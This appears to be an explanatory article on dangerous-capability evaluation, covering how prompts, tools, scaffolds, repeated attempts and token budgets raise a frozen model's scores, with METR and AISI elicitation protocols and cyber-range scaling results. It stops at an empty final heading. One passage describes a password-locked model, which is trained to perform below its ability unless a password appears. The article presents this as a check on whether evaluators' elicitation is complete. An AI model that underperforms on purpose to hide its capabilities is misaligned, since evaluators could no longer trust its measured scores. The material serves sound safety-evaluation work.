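# How much prompts, retrieval and tools can raise a fixed AI model's dangerous capabilities

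## What is being estimated

A large language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets during training. Even if the weights stay fixed after training, the model's performance can change. A model that fails a task when given only the question may pass once it has a search engine, a place to run code, or ten attempts instead of one. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* concludes that anyone who evaluates an agent, which is a model that works through a task over many steps, evaluates the model and the software around it together.

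AI companies and government institutes test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to build biological weapons or breaking into computer networks. They test each model with their own set-up of prompts, retrieval and tools, but other people will later run the same model in different set-ups, some of which may be better. Evaluators therefore want to know how much further someone else could raise the model's score without changing its weights.

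### A frozen model and its surroundings

A frozen model is one whose weights stay fixed. Further training, or fine-tuning, changes the weights and so falls outside the question. An option is anything around the model that someone can set. The most familiar option is the prompt, the text the model receives, which may include advice on how to do the task and worked examples of similar tasks. Retrieval lets the model search a collection of documents and read what it finds. Tools let it act, for instance by running a command or cropping an image. An agent loop feeds the result of each action back to the model so that it can choose the next, and memory preserves notes when the history grows too long to fit in the model's input. Other options are the number of attempts the model gets and its inference budget, the computing it may use on a task, usually counted in tokens (fragments of words).

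The scaffold, which many papers call a harness, is the program that supplies prompts, runs tools and manages all this text. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* also includes generating several answers and choosing the best, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. The institute calls this kind of work elicitation, the deliberate effort to get a model's best possible performance.

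A configuration is one complete setting of all the options. As a harmless example, Anthropic tested its model Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 on Chartography, a set of 100 tasks about unusual charts such as wind roses and contour maps. In one configuration the model had only the image. In the other it also had a tool for cropping the picture and an isolated workspace containing the image file and standard software libraries. The weights and the effort setting were the same. The model scored 42.6% without the tools and 86.2% with them. On GDP.pdf, a benchmark about dense professional documents, a similar set of tools made almost no difference, with scores of 85.4% without them and 85.1% with them. Tools help on tasks where the lack of them was limiting the model's performance, and a gain on one set of tasks is poor evidence of a gain on another.

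### Configuration uplift

Write M for the frozen model, c for a configuration, and fix a set of tasks. J(M, c) is then the expected success rate: the probability that M solves a task when it runs under c, averaged over the tasks. It has to be an expectation because the same model in the same configuration can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Let C be the configuration space, the set of all configurations under consideration, and let c₀ be a stated baseline. Then

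configuration uplift = max J(M, c) over all c in C, minus J(M, c₀).

If C contains only the two Chartography configurations, and c₀ is the one without tools, the uplift is 43.6 points. Adding a third configuration to C can raise the uplift but not lower it.

The figure can't be interpreted without knowing what C allows. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from public software projects. In early runs with web access, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of trials. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut the network connection, which was right for measuring skill at repair. But an evaluator estimating what an attacker could do has a reason to keep web access, since the attacker will have it.

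The baseline matters just as much. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 reaches 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. The uplift over these two configurations is 9.5 points if c₀ is the standardised scaffold and zero if c₀ is Claude Code. Some published results that seem to conflict may differ mainly in their baselines. *StarHarness* (2026) reports gains of 10.7 to 46.3 points over its baselines from a scaffold that an automated search had evolved for enterprise tasks. Liu and Han compared three production scaffolds with one another, and on their larger task set they could show that eight of twelve single-model differences were within 5 points. A mature product leaves less room for improvement than a minimal scaffold, but the benchmarks also differ,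 so the baseline cannot account for the whole contrast.

A spending limit b restricts C to configurations that cost no more than b. Raising the limit keeps all of these and can add others, so the maximum cannot fall as the budget grows. But a more expensive configuration can perform worse than a cheaper one. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol in several scaffolds and found that Nanobot cost 2.97 times as much as OpenClaw but fully completed a smaller share of tasks.

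The AI Security Institute points out that malicious actors differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and the computing they can afford. In the notation above, each kind of actor has a different C, so a model's configuration uplift depends on which actor is using it. Some researchers convert the gain into an equivalent amount of extra training computation, but the result still depends on the actor.

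### One configuration for everything, or one per task

The maximum in the formula is the best average score from using a single configuration on every task. Choosing the best configuration for each task separately can raise that average and never lowers it. Suppose configuration A solves one task 90% of the time and a second task 20% of the time, while configuration B solves them 30% and 80% of the time. Each configuration averages 55%, but using A for the first task and B for the second averages 85%.

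An attacker with one goal cares about one task, so the higher figure is often closer to the threat. But the attacker has to know, or find out, which configuration suits that task. *TTHE* (2026) gives some idea of how much performance is lost without that knowledge. Its system writes new scaffolds as it works through batches of database questions, and a judge without the answer key picks one scaffold for each batch. The chosen scaffolds solved 25 of 50 questions. Picking from the same finalists with the answer key would have solved 32. Some of that difference is probably luck, because picking with the answer key selects whichever scaffold happened to succeed on that run.

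The best scaffold seems to vary from case to case. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared 66 pairings of model and scaffold and found that the best scaffold for a given model depended on the task setting, though each pairing had only one counted run per task. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) looked for one scaffold that would work across 12 pairings of model and problem, and found none significantly better than a simple baseline. An evaluator who uses one scaffold for every task may therefore understate what a patient attacker could achieve on a particular task.

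### One attempt or several

Benchmarks usually report pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves in a single attempt. Pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a task that the model solves one time in five comes out at 67% for k = 5. Evaluators do not know p. They make n attempts, count s successes, and for each task compute

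pass@k = 1 − (n − s choose k) / (n choose k),

a formula that Zine, Quinton and Rouvoy (2026), in *Pimp My LLM*, take from earlier work on code generation. The fraction is the share of all possible draws of k attempts from the n that contain no success. Averaging over tasks gives the benchmark score.

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k attempts is correct, even if nobody can tell which one. This is harmless for some goals, such as breaking into a server, where the person knows when an attempt has worked. But someone following a laboratory procedure may learn of a mistake only weeks later, after paying for the materials, so pass@1 is the more realistic measure for them. In terms of J, "k attempts and a perfect checker" is one more configuration, and an evaluator should include it in C only if the actor could have such a checker.

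### Three meanings of "bound"

Evaluators would like to state an upper limit on the capability anyone will get out of a model. The word "bound" refers to three different kinds of statement here, and only one of them gives that limit.

Suppose an evaluator tests 60 configurations drawn at random from 10,000, and the best one scores 41%. Ignoring measurement noise, this best-found score is a lower bound on the true maximum. Every elicitation effort yields such a bound, however well or badly it is done. A very low score also deserves suspicion. Anthropic's engineers warn that when a frontier model fails a task on every one of many trials, the task itself is usually broken.

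Because the draws were random, the evaluator can also give a percentile guarantee. With about 95% confidence, the best of the 60 lies in the top 5% of the space, so at most 500 configurations beat it. This guarantee covers configurations nobody has tested, but it doesn't limit how much better those 500 are. One of them might score 42%, or 95%. An attacker also doesn't have to draw at random, and a competent one will search for configurations in that top 5%.

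A true ceiling is a number that J(M, c) cannot exceed for any c in C. One hundred per cent is always a ceiling, but not a useful one. To get a lower ceiling, the evaluator must either measure every configuration in a finite space or assume something about how the untested configurations relate to the tested ones. In that second case, the ceiling is reliable only to the extent that the assumption is.

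### Configurable software

Software engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models. Compilers, databases and video encoders have many settings, and users want to know which combination runs fastest or produces the smallest file. *Learning Software Configuration Spaces* (Pereira, Martin and colleagues, 2019) surveys the research. Its extreme case is the Linux kernel, which has more than 15,000 options, most of which can take three values. About 300 on/off options are enough to allow more combinations than there are atoms in the universe. Researchers can't measure them all, so they measure a sample and train a statistical model to predict the rest. The survey calls this "sampling, measuring, learning".

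The terms carry over to AI systems fairly directly:

| Configurable software | AI system around a frozen model |
|---|---|
| Option: a compiler switch, an encoder setting | Prompt style, search tool, token limit |
| Configuration: one value for every option | One complete set-up of prompt, tools, scaffold and budget |
| Constraint: two switches that exclude each other | A browsing tool that cannot work offline |
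| Workload: the video to compress, the program to compile | The task set |
| Performance: running time, file size | Success rate |

Zine and colleagues described the text-generation settings of Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used software library, in the way engineers describe configurable software. They counted about 9.37 trillion valid configurations, which would take almost 300,000 years to test at one per second. They varied settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, but did not vary the prompts. They measured energy use, speed and accuracy on programming exercises. *GEAR* (2026) describes systems of several cooperating agents in the same way. Neither work deals with dangerous capabilities. The idea that the software methods can be applied to those capabilities is inferred from the resemblance in the table, and it needs checking at each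 step.

The evidence supports the workload row well. *Input Sensitivity on the Performance of Configurable Systems* (Lesoil, Acher and colleagues, 2021) reports measurements of eight programs, each run on many inputs. Configurations tuned to the input performed on average 1.38 times as well as configurations borrowed from another input (the average leaves out the database SQLite, whose many measures would have skewed it). The loss from borrowing varied widely. It was small for the compression tool xz, but for one PDF file the tool poppler took ten times as long with a borrowed configuration as with the best one. Sorting the inputs into a few groups that responded similarly removed most of the loss in several programs. For AI systems, this suggests using one configuration for each family of similar tasks, as a compromise between one for everything and one per task.

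The match is weaker in the first row because a compiler switch has a short list of values, while a prompt is open-ended text whose possibilities nobody can list in full. An evaluator can choose twenty prompt styles and treat them as an option's values, but any guarantee then covers only those twenty. Scaffolds also keep changing. Liu and Han cite a count of more than two releases a day for popular ones, so an evaluator's description of the space will be missing entries within months.

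Performance is the other row where the comparison is weak. Two runs of an encoder on the same video will normally produce files of the same size, and timings usually vary only a little. But an AI agent can pass a task and then fail it with nothing changed. Liu and Han call a repeat run a rerun, and they cite earlier work in which the scores from ten reruns of one set-up on SWE-bench Verified differed by as much as 6 points. Software methods that treat each measurement as exact will therefore sometimes select a configuration that scored best by chance.

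### Human uplift

In discussions of AI risk, "uplift" more often means how much a person gains from having the AI. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define it as the performance of people with AI help divided by that of people with ordinary resources such as web search. They recommend that every study test people alone, the AI alone, and the two together, but only the test of the AI alone resembles J(M, c).

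The two quantities can differ. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate on biology tasks as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), which is a large human uplift. Yet the models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices failed to elicit what the models could already do. A better scaffold would raise J without helping a novice who never installs it, and a short course in prompting might help the novice without changing the maximum of J. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) argues for randomised trials because benchmarks cannot settle whether novices can elicit expert-level performance.

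Configuration still affects human uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues list scaffolding and extra inference compute among the conditions that an uplift study should specify in advance and, where possible, vary. A trial in which novices use a plain chat window gives little indication of what a skilled team could get from the same weights.

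## The case for expert elicitation plus a safety margin

The usual way to find out what a skilled team could get from a model is to have one spend days or weeks improving the prompts, tools and scaffold. The team records its best score, then adds a margin for improvements that other people may find later. The main argument for this practice is that an attacker would work in much the same way, by noticing what goes wrong and fixing it. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the team's effort and its choice of margin.

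### Tuning on some tasks, scoring on others

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do without human help, published an example protocol for judging whether a model could carry out harmful tasks on its own (METR, 2024). Evaluators improve the agent on development tasks, then run it on separate test tasks. They give it a computing budget of at least twice what it would cost to have a person do the same task. METR intended the whole exercise to take a small team about a month and a few million dollars. The evaluators have made enough effort if another team could not rapidly and predictably raise the score on the test tasks.

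Evaluators keep the tasks used for tuning separate from those used for the final score because a team can fit a prompt to the quirks of particular tasks, which raises the score only on those tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, lists tuning on the reported tasks among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends three sets with no task in common: two to five tasks for exploring by hand, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. These shares are a rule of thumb, and they work poorly for small benchmarks. With 40 tasks, only 8 to 12 remain for the final score, so a single task moves the result by at least 8 percentage points.

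The AI Security Institute has an elicitation checklist for its own teams. Researchers fix a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study. They correct egregious failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, and try prompting techniques that might help, such as asking the model to reason step by step. They report both failed and successful attempts, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. The institute calls elicitation part science and part craft, and treats the more creative items on the list as evolving norms. Two competent teams could follow the list and still end up with different configurations, and they wouldn't know how far apart their scores were without comparing them.

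### Which failures count

METR's separate elicitation guidelines cover what to do when the tuned agent still fails. Evaluators first fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use tools, and give it their best scaffold. Then they read the records of failed runs and sort the failures.

METR calls a failure spurious if it has little to do with the model's ability and one small fix would remove it on nearly every task. For example, the scaffold may have cut off the instructions, or the model may have refused on ethical grounds or submitted an unchecked answer with most of its tokens unused. A real failure has no obvious fix, such as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. Some failures fall in between because a change that helps on one task would hurt on another. For example, an agent may run out of tokens because it checks every step, but it needs that careful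 checking on other tasks.

The team can stop tuning once it has dealt with all the spurious failures and all the other major kinds of failure, or once it has addressed the five biggest causes of failure and new ones keep appearing. On the test tasks, evaluators either repair any remaining spurious failure and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. They count real failures as failures, and may treat tradeoffs as either spurious or real.

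When evaluators count a failed run as a success because they believe a small repair would have fixed it, the result is no longer a best-found score, since no configuration that anyone ran has reached it. The score is too high if a model that refused would have failed the task anyway. METR accepts this because it wants to estimate what moderate effort could achieve without making the evaluators do all of that work.

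METR also guards against evaluators who want a low score by requiring that their decisions to exclude or repeat runs not reduce the total. A much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks suggests overfitting, and failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation. Reading the records of test runs is a lot of work, but it does uncover faults. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports refusals and faulty tool use among 6,390 records, and either can be mistaken for inability in a table of scores.

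At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that they believe their margin is sufficient. The first declaration means only that they know of no approach that would predictably bring large gains within a week. METR concedes that if another team tried 100 strategies, one of them might do so. METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only" and had not yet run a full evaluation that followed them.

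### Where the margin enters

In METR's protocol, the margin is an adjustment to a time horizon. METR groups tasks into levels by how long they take a person. Level 0 covers one to four minutes, and each level is four times as long as the one below, up to 64–256 hours at level 6. Adding up the model's average success rates at all the levels gives L, and the horizon in hours is

H = 4^L / 60.

In one of METR's examples, a model has success rates of 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% on the first five levels and zero above them, which gives an L of 3.34 and a horizon of 1.7 hours. If a better scaffold raised the 50% to 75% and the 10% to 35%, L would rise by 0.5 and the horizon would double to 3.4 hours. A safety margin on this scale therefore has to be large to cover moderate gains on the harder tasks.

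To reach a decision, a developer chooses how much risk of catastrophe it will tolerate and estimates the horizon at which an agent could cause one. It then raises the measured horizon to allow for later elicitation and further training, and compares the result with that estimate. METR described this procedure without supplying the numbers, saying it had no mapping from scores to precautions that it felt able to defend. It did offer one deliberately conservative estimate, that a risk of catastrophe above 0.1% seemed unlikely if the measured horizon was below one hour, even after a fourfold increase in training.

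A developer can also add a safety margin by lowering the score at which a model counts as dangerous. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) recommends a "safety buffer" of this kind and cites Anthropic's policy of that year. Under that policy, a model passed a task if it succeeded in 10% of attempts, and it reached the danger threshold if it passed half the tasks. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, so the rule allows for an attacker who keeps trying or makes the model more reliable. The rule gives little protection when the model scores zero until someone supplies a missing tool.

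### METR's 2024 experiment

How large the margin should be is partly a question of fact, and in 2024 METR tried to measure it. The test set had 195 tasks in 12 families, among them programming exercises, broken servers to repair and questions that required web research. METR wrote four scaffolds of increasing complexity:

- a basic one that could run Bash and Python commands;
- a version using OpenAI's chat format and its built-in method for calling tools;
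- a version with added tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images;
- a version that proposed eight actions at every step and let a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, choose among them.

Each agent could spend 500,000 tokens per task, and by that point performance had levelled off.

In the basic scaffold, GPT-4 before OpenAI's later training solved 5% of the tasks (±2 points). The June 2023 release, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations, solved 30% (±6). METR's scaffold work then raised the June release's score to 38% (±6). The rise from 5% to 30% came from changes to the weights, so only the last 8 points are relevant to a frozen model, and even the improved scaffold used a fine-tuned copy of GPT-4 to choose among actions.

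METR reports that the last step was not statistically significant. If the two error ranges are independent, the difference is 8 points give or take about 8.5, so the data are compatible with both no gain and a gain of 16 points. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has trained it competently as an agent, though it still expected substantial room for improvement. It was easy to make an agent worse, as two public scaffolds of the time, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one.

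METR gave reasons why its figures might be too high. It had picked tasks whose difficulty was likely to show differences between these agents, and it kept some task families only after seeing an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo succeed at them, which may have exaggerated the differences. It had also spent only a day or two on prompts for the original GPT-4, and more work on them would probably have raised the 5%.

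METR's reasons for thinking the figures too low matter more for dangerous capabilities. It had tried only some of the obvious techniques and could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's service, which offered one kind of training. More importantly, most of the tasks were ordinary. OpenAI had presumably optimised GPT-4 for such work, and METR thought easy improvements might remain on tasks closer to the actual threats. Evaluators therefore can't derive a margin for those tasks from the 8 points.

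### Gains measured in training compute

Eight points on METR's tasks can't be compared directly with eight points on a chemistry exam. Davidson and colleagues therefore convert gains on different benchmarks into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches some score with an enhancement, and a model without the enhancement would need training compute C′ to reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

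One of their cases concerns school mathematics problems. A model with 6 billion weights produced 100 solutions to each problem, and a verifier, a copy fine-tuned to recognise correct solutions, chose one. Together they outscored a model with 175 billion weights that answered directly and had taken about 26 times as much computing to train, so the gain is equivalent to more than 26 times the training compute. Where no such pair of models exists, they estimate the gain by interpolation. For example, an improved verifier added 8 points on a mathematics benchmark where 200 times as much training compute had added 20. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, those 8 points are equivalent to multiplying it by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

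Davidson and colleagues sort the enhancements into five kinds. They took all the figures from other people's experiments.

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running, against the plain model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, fine-tuned to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions | same |
| Prompting | A few solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one language benchmark, less on others | 5 to 50 times |
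| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that explores many partial solutions | over 10 on a programming benchmark | about 80 times |
| Choosing among solutions | A verifier that ranks 100 answers | over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 times |
| Better training data | Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | about 10 on a range of benchmarks | same |

Most of the surveyed enhancements scored above 5, and some above 20. Several of the enhancements involve extra training. The LATS agent and solved examples in the prompt don't change the weights, but they make each answer far more expensive.

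The estimated gains from solved examples, an agent and a verifier cannot reliably be multiplied to give a combined gain of 26 × 10 × 26, or 6,760 times the training compute. The estimates come from different models on different benchmarks, and the enhancements may fix the same mistakes. If a solved example in the prompt already prevents an error, a verifier has no error to catch. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish, but they found too few experiments that tested enhancements both separately and together to say by how much.

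The unit has other problems. On a benchmark where extra training barely helps, a small improvement converts into an enormous multiple. The formula gave 1.2 million for one combination of fine-tuning and majority voting, and the researchers regard some such estimates as implausible. The ratio is meaningless for many agent scaffolds, because no amount of training lets a model browse the web without a browser. The baselines are also plain models from 2023 or earlier. An evaluator whose agent already has tools, worked examples and a way to choose among answers already has the gains from them and shouldn't add them again as a margin. The margin is for whatever the team has not thought of, which these figures do not measure.

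### One team's scaffold against the public best

A more direct comparison is between a simple scaffold and the best public one for the same model. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, gave models a command line, a Python shell and a file editor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified this way. The best public scaffold known to use that model solved 62.2%, an uplift of 29 points. METR's smaller gain came from one team working on tasks it had never used for development. The 62.2% is the best of many teams' leaderboard entries, and leading scaffolds often use prompts written for that benchmark and more compute. Some of the 29 points may not carry over to other tasks, but an attacker with a single goal would also tailor a scaffold to it.

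Pimpale and colleagues used both kinds of score to make forecasts, predicting a model's user rating from its release date and its benchmark score from that rating. The low-elicitation forecast used only results from their own scaffold, and the high-elicitation forecast added the public leaderboards. For January 2026, they forecast a SWE-bench Verified score of 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation. They expected models to reach 90% around March 2026 with high elicitation, but not until January 2028 with low elicitation. If the high-elicitation forecast is right, an evaluator who relies on weak elicitation would expect that score almost two years too late.

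On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the two forecasts for January 2026 were only 11 points apart, at 55% and 66%. Pimpale and colleagues attribute this to people having put much less effort into eliciting performance on Cybench. The same problem could make a safety margin based on published gaps too small. Few people publish scaffolds for dangerous tasks, so the published gap on those tasks may be small because few people have tried to improve performance.

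### What rules and company policies require

The safety and security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers elicitation. According to the summary of Appendix 3.2 in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the code must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, minimise under-elicitation, and match both the capabilities of potential misusers and the expected use of the model. Examples include adapting test-time compute, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompts. The summary does not include a numerical limit on under-elicitation.

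Signing the code is voluntary. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that companies may show in other ways that they meet the EU's AI Act, and that the European Commission could enforce the rules for such models from August 2, 2026.

The 10% and 50% figures come from Anthropic's 2023 policy, and company policies change quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 8, 2026, and has sections on risk reports and on the selection, timing and access of external reviewers.

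### Too little time and no derivation

Actual evaluations fall furthest short of the method in the time and access testers get. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the EU code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Yet the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, another outside tester, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with three weeks or less usually cannot build their own scaffolds or repeat failed tests. They therefore cannot do much of what METR's guidelines require, while an attacker can keep working for as long as the model is available.

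Testers need good access to the model as well as time. Most outside testers can only send the model text and read its replies, so their results depend heavily on which techniques they try. Charnock and colleagues point out that a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests would help testers tell whether the model is refusing a task or can't do it. Seeing the probabilities the model assigns to each word would make estimates less noisy for the same number of runs.

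Even with more time, the evaluators would have only a lower bound. Davidson and colleagues propose their buffer for that reason, but neither their compute-equivalent gains nor METR's 8 points determine how large it should be, so evaluators could cite the same evidence for adding 10 points or 30.

If a developer retests its model, the safety margin has to last only until the next test. The UK AI Security Institute describes a schedule under which new tests would follow both significant changes to the system, such as new tools, and outside research that lets users get more capability out of the model. Davidson and colleagues add that a developer may need a smaller margin if it monitors how customers use its model and can cut off a risky enhancement. Neither measure helps once someone has stolen the weights or the developer has published them, because the developer can no longer withdraw the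 model.

METR suggests checking old evaluations by having a second team try to beat the first team's score. If evaluators did this routinely and published the differences, they would have a record of how far expert teams usually fall short and could use it to set the margin. Pimpale and colleagues' 29-point shortfall would be a poor first entry because they deliberately kept their own scaffold simple, and the margin should be based on teams that tried hard.

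### Fine-tuning as a harder comparison

Fine-tuning a copy of the model can show whether prompts and scaffolds have left much of the original's ability unused. Suppose a team fine-tunes a copy on tasks like those in the test and gives it the same tools. If the copy scores 60% where the best configuration of the original scored 35%, the original may have abilities that its prompts failed to bring out. But fine-tuning changes the model, so the copy may also have learned something new. If the copy scores no higher, a better prompt is less likely to make a large difference.

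Charnock and colleagues say that fine-tuning gives a more reliable upper bound on capability because it draws out behaviour that prompting does not. Fine-tuning can still underestimate capability, since evaluators may choose poor training examples. METR also thought that full access to GPT-4's weights might have produced substantially stronger results than OpenAI's fine-tuning service did.

METR also proposes running the whole evaluation on a password-locked model, one trained to perform below its real ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the lock lowers the final score, the evaluators' elicitation has missed some of the model's abilities.

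Computing power is rarely an obstacle to fine-tuning, which Davidson and colleagues found typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Permission to fine-tune is harder to get, because leaked training examples or methods for bypassing safeguards could help attackers. Where a developer publishes the weights or sells fine-tuning to customers, attackers can fine-tune the model too, so evaluators have to include the fine-tuned score in the risk estimate itself.

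## The case for reporting capability by attacker budget

The best score a team finds depends partly on how much computing it pays for, and an attacker may pay for far more. In the lecture slides *RL for LLMs*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown (2026) puts the usual budget of a safety evaluation below $100 and says a determined state could easily spend $10 million. He concludes that evaluators should plot scores against computing instead of reporting one number. In the abstract of his conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, he also proposes updating preparedness frameworks, the company policies on dangerous capabilities, to account for heavy spending.

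Let C(b) be the configuration space under a spending limit b. The curve to report is then

J*(b) = max J(M, c) over all c in C(b),

the best success rate that anyone could reach for b. On this view there is no single maximum worth looking for, and if the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, nobody knows the maximum for larger ones. Like any best-found score, the curve that evaluators measure is only a lower bound on J*.

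### Larger budgets on hacking tasks

In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular tested whether ordinary evaluation budgets were too small to show what models could do. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one step of the agent. Typical evaluations allowed a tenth to a fiftieth as much. AISI also used compaction, which condenses the history of a long run so the model can keep working within its input limit.

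According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let agents solve about another 8% of the institute's tasks. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60, so the total cost of such testing depends mostly on the number of tasks and repeats. AISI warns that its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate the success rates precisely.

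A second study, AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent must attack in many successive steps. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%, with no plateau. On a company network with 32 steps, the average at 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. If the 59% is a relative gain and applies to Opus 4.6, that model would reach about 15.6 steps, which fits the average of 16 reported by the news site The Decoder. The best single run completed 22 steps. On a seven-step industrial control system, the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps.

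AISI later found plateaus when it applied a numerical test to other models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) counted a curve as flat if it gained less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens at the end of the tested range. Two of five models met that test on the company network: Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had stalled at a low level, and Claude Mythos Preview, which had completed most of the steps and had little left to gain. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version of Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in six of ten attempts.

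### Seven benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, also ran six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. They used one simple scaffold throughout, with compaction and up to 999 submissions per run. In half the runs the model learned whether each submission was correct. They recorded how many tokens each run had used when it reached its best score, so that one long run supplied a result for every smaller budget as well. (This assumes that the agent would have worked in the same way under a tighter limit.)

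| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
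| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The first two gains have margins of error of more than 10 points, and the FrontierMath sample had only twelve problems. The small gains on software depend on the baseline. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the same two software benchmarks, but that is for an increase from 1 million tokens to 10 million. McFadyen and colleagues started from the much larger budgets that testers already use.

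Raising the budget more than 600-fold barely changed scores on HealthBench. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. AISI adds that its scaffold or automated grader may have hidden some improvement.

Readers often can't tell what budget produced a published score. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources reporting results on these benchmarks and on AISI's cyber tasks, and found that 42 gave no token limit and 57 gave no cost limit.

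### Why newer models gain more

AISI observed that older agents lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long runs. Giving them extra tokens mostly prolonged attempts that had already gone wrong. McFadyen and colleagues compared successive models task by task and found that the newer ones solved more tasks on all six benchmarks, including AISI's cyber tasks. The newer models also succeeded more consistently on tasks they could solve on five of the six benchmarks, and used fewer tokens on four.

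Long tasks also need more tokens. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled person would need. Token use grew roughly as the human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long one takes millions, and a week's work would take billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones where a better model could show its advantage. AISI now estimates that the company-network attack would take an expert 20 hours, and no model it tested finished the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens.

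Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found a different pattern in published benchmark scores. Returns diminished in every half-year period, and the gain per extra token did not consistently rise over time, though newer models generally kept improving up to larger budgets. Most of this data comes from maths and science exams, and the curves combine scores from different models, whereas AISI gave the same models more and more tokens.

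The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained clearly more from each tenfold increase in budget on cyber tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but with little or no such trend on Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-Bench Pro or HealthBench. The claim that newer models benefit more from large budgets is well supported for hacking but doubtful as a general rule.

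### The measured pace of progress

AISI tracks progress in hacking by an 80% time horizon, which is how long a task would take an expert if a model succeeds at it 80% of the time. It caps each task at 2.5 million tokens so that results stay comparable over the years. In February 2026, it estimated that the best models' horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

With 50 million tokens per task, the trend for models released over the past year is about 60% steeper, which shortens the doubling time from five months to about three. For current frontier models, the larger budget raises the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because it exceeds the length of AISI's longest task, which AISI gave as 12 hours in May. But the larger budget clearly raises the horizon, and a government that planned by the low-budget trend would expect dangerous capabilities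 too late.

### What $36 of computing bought

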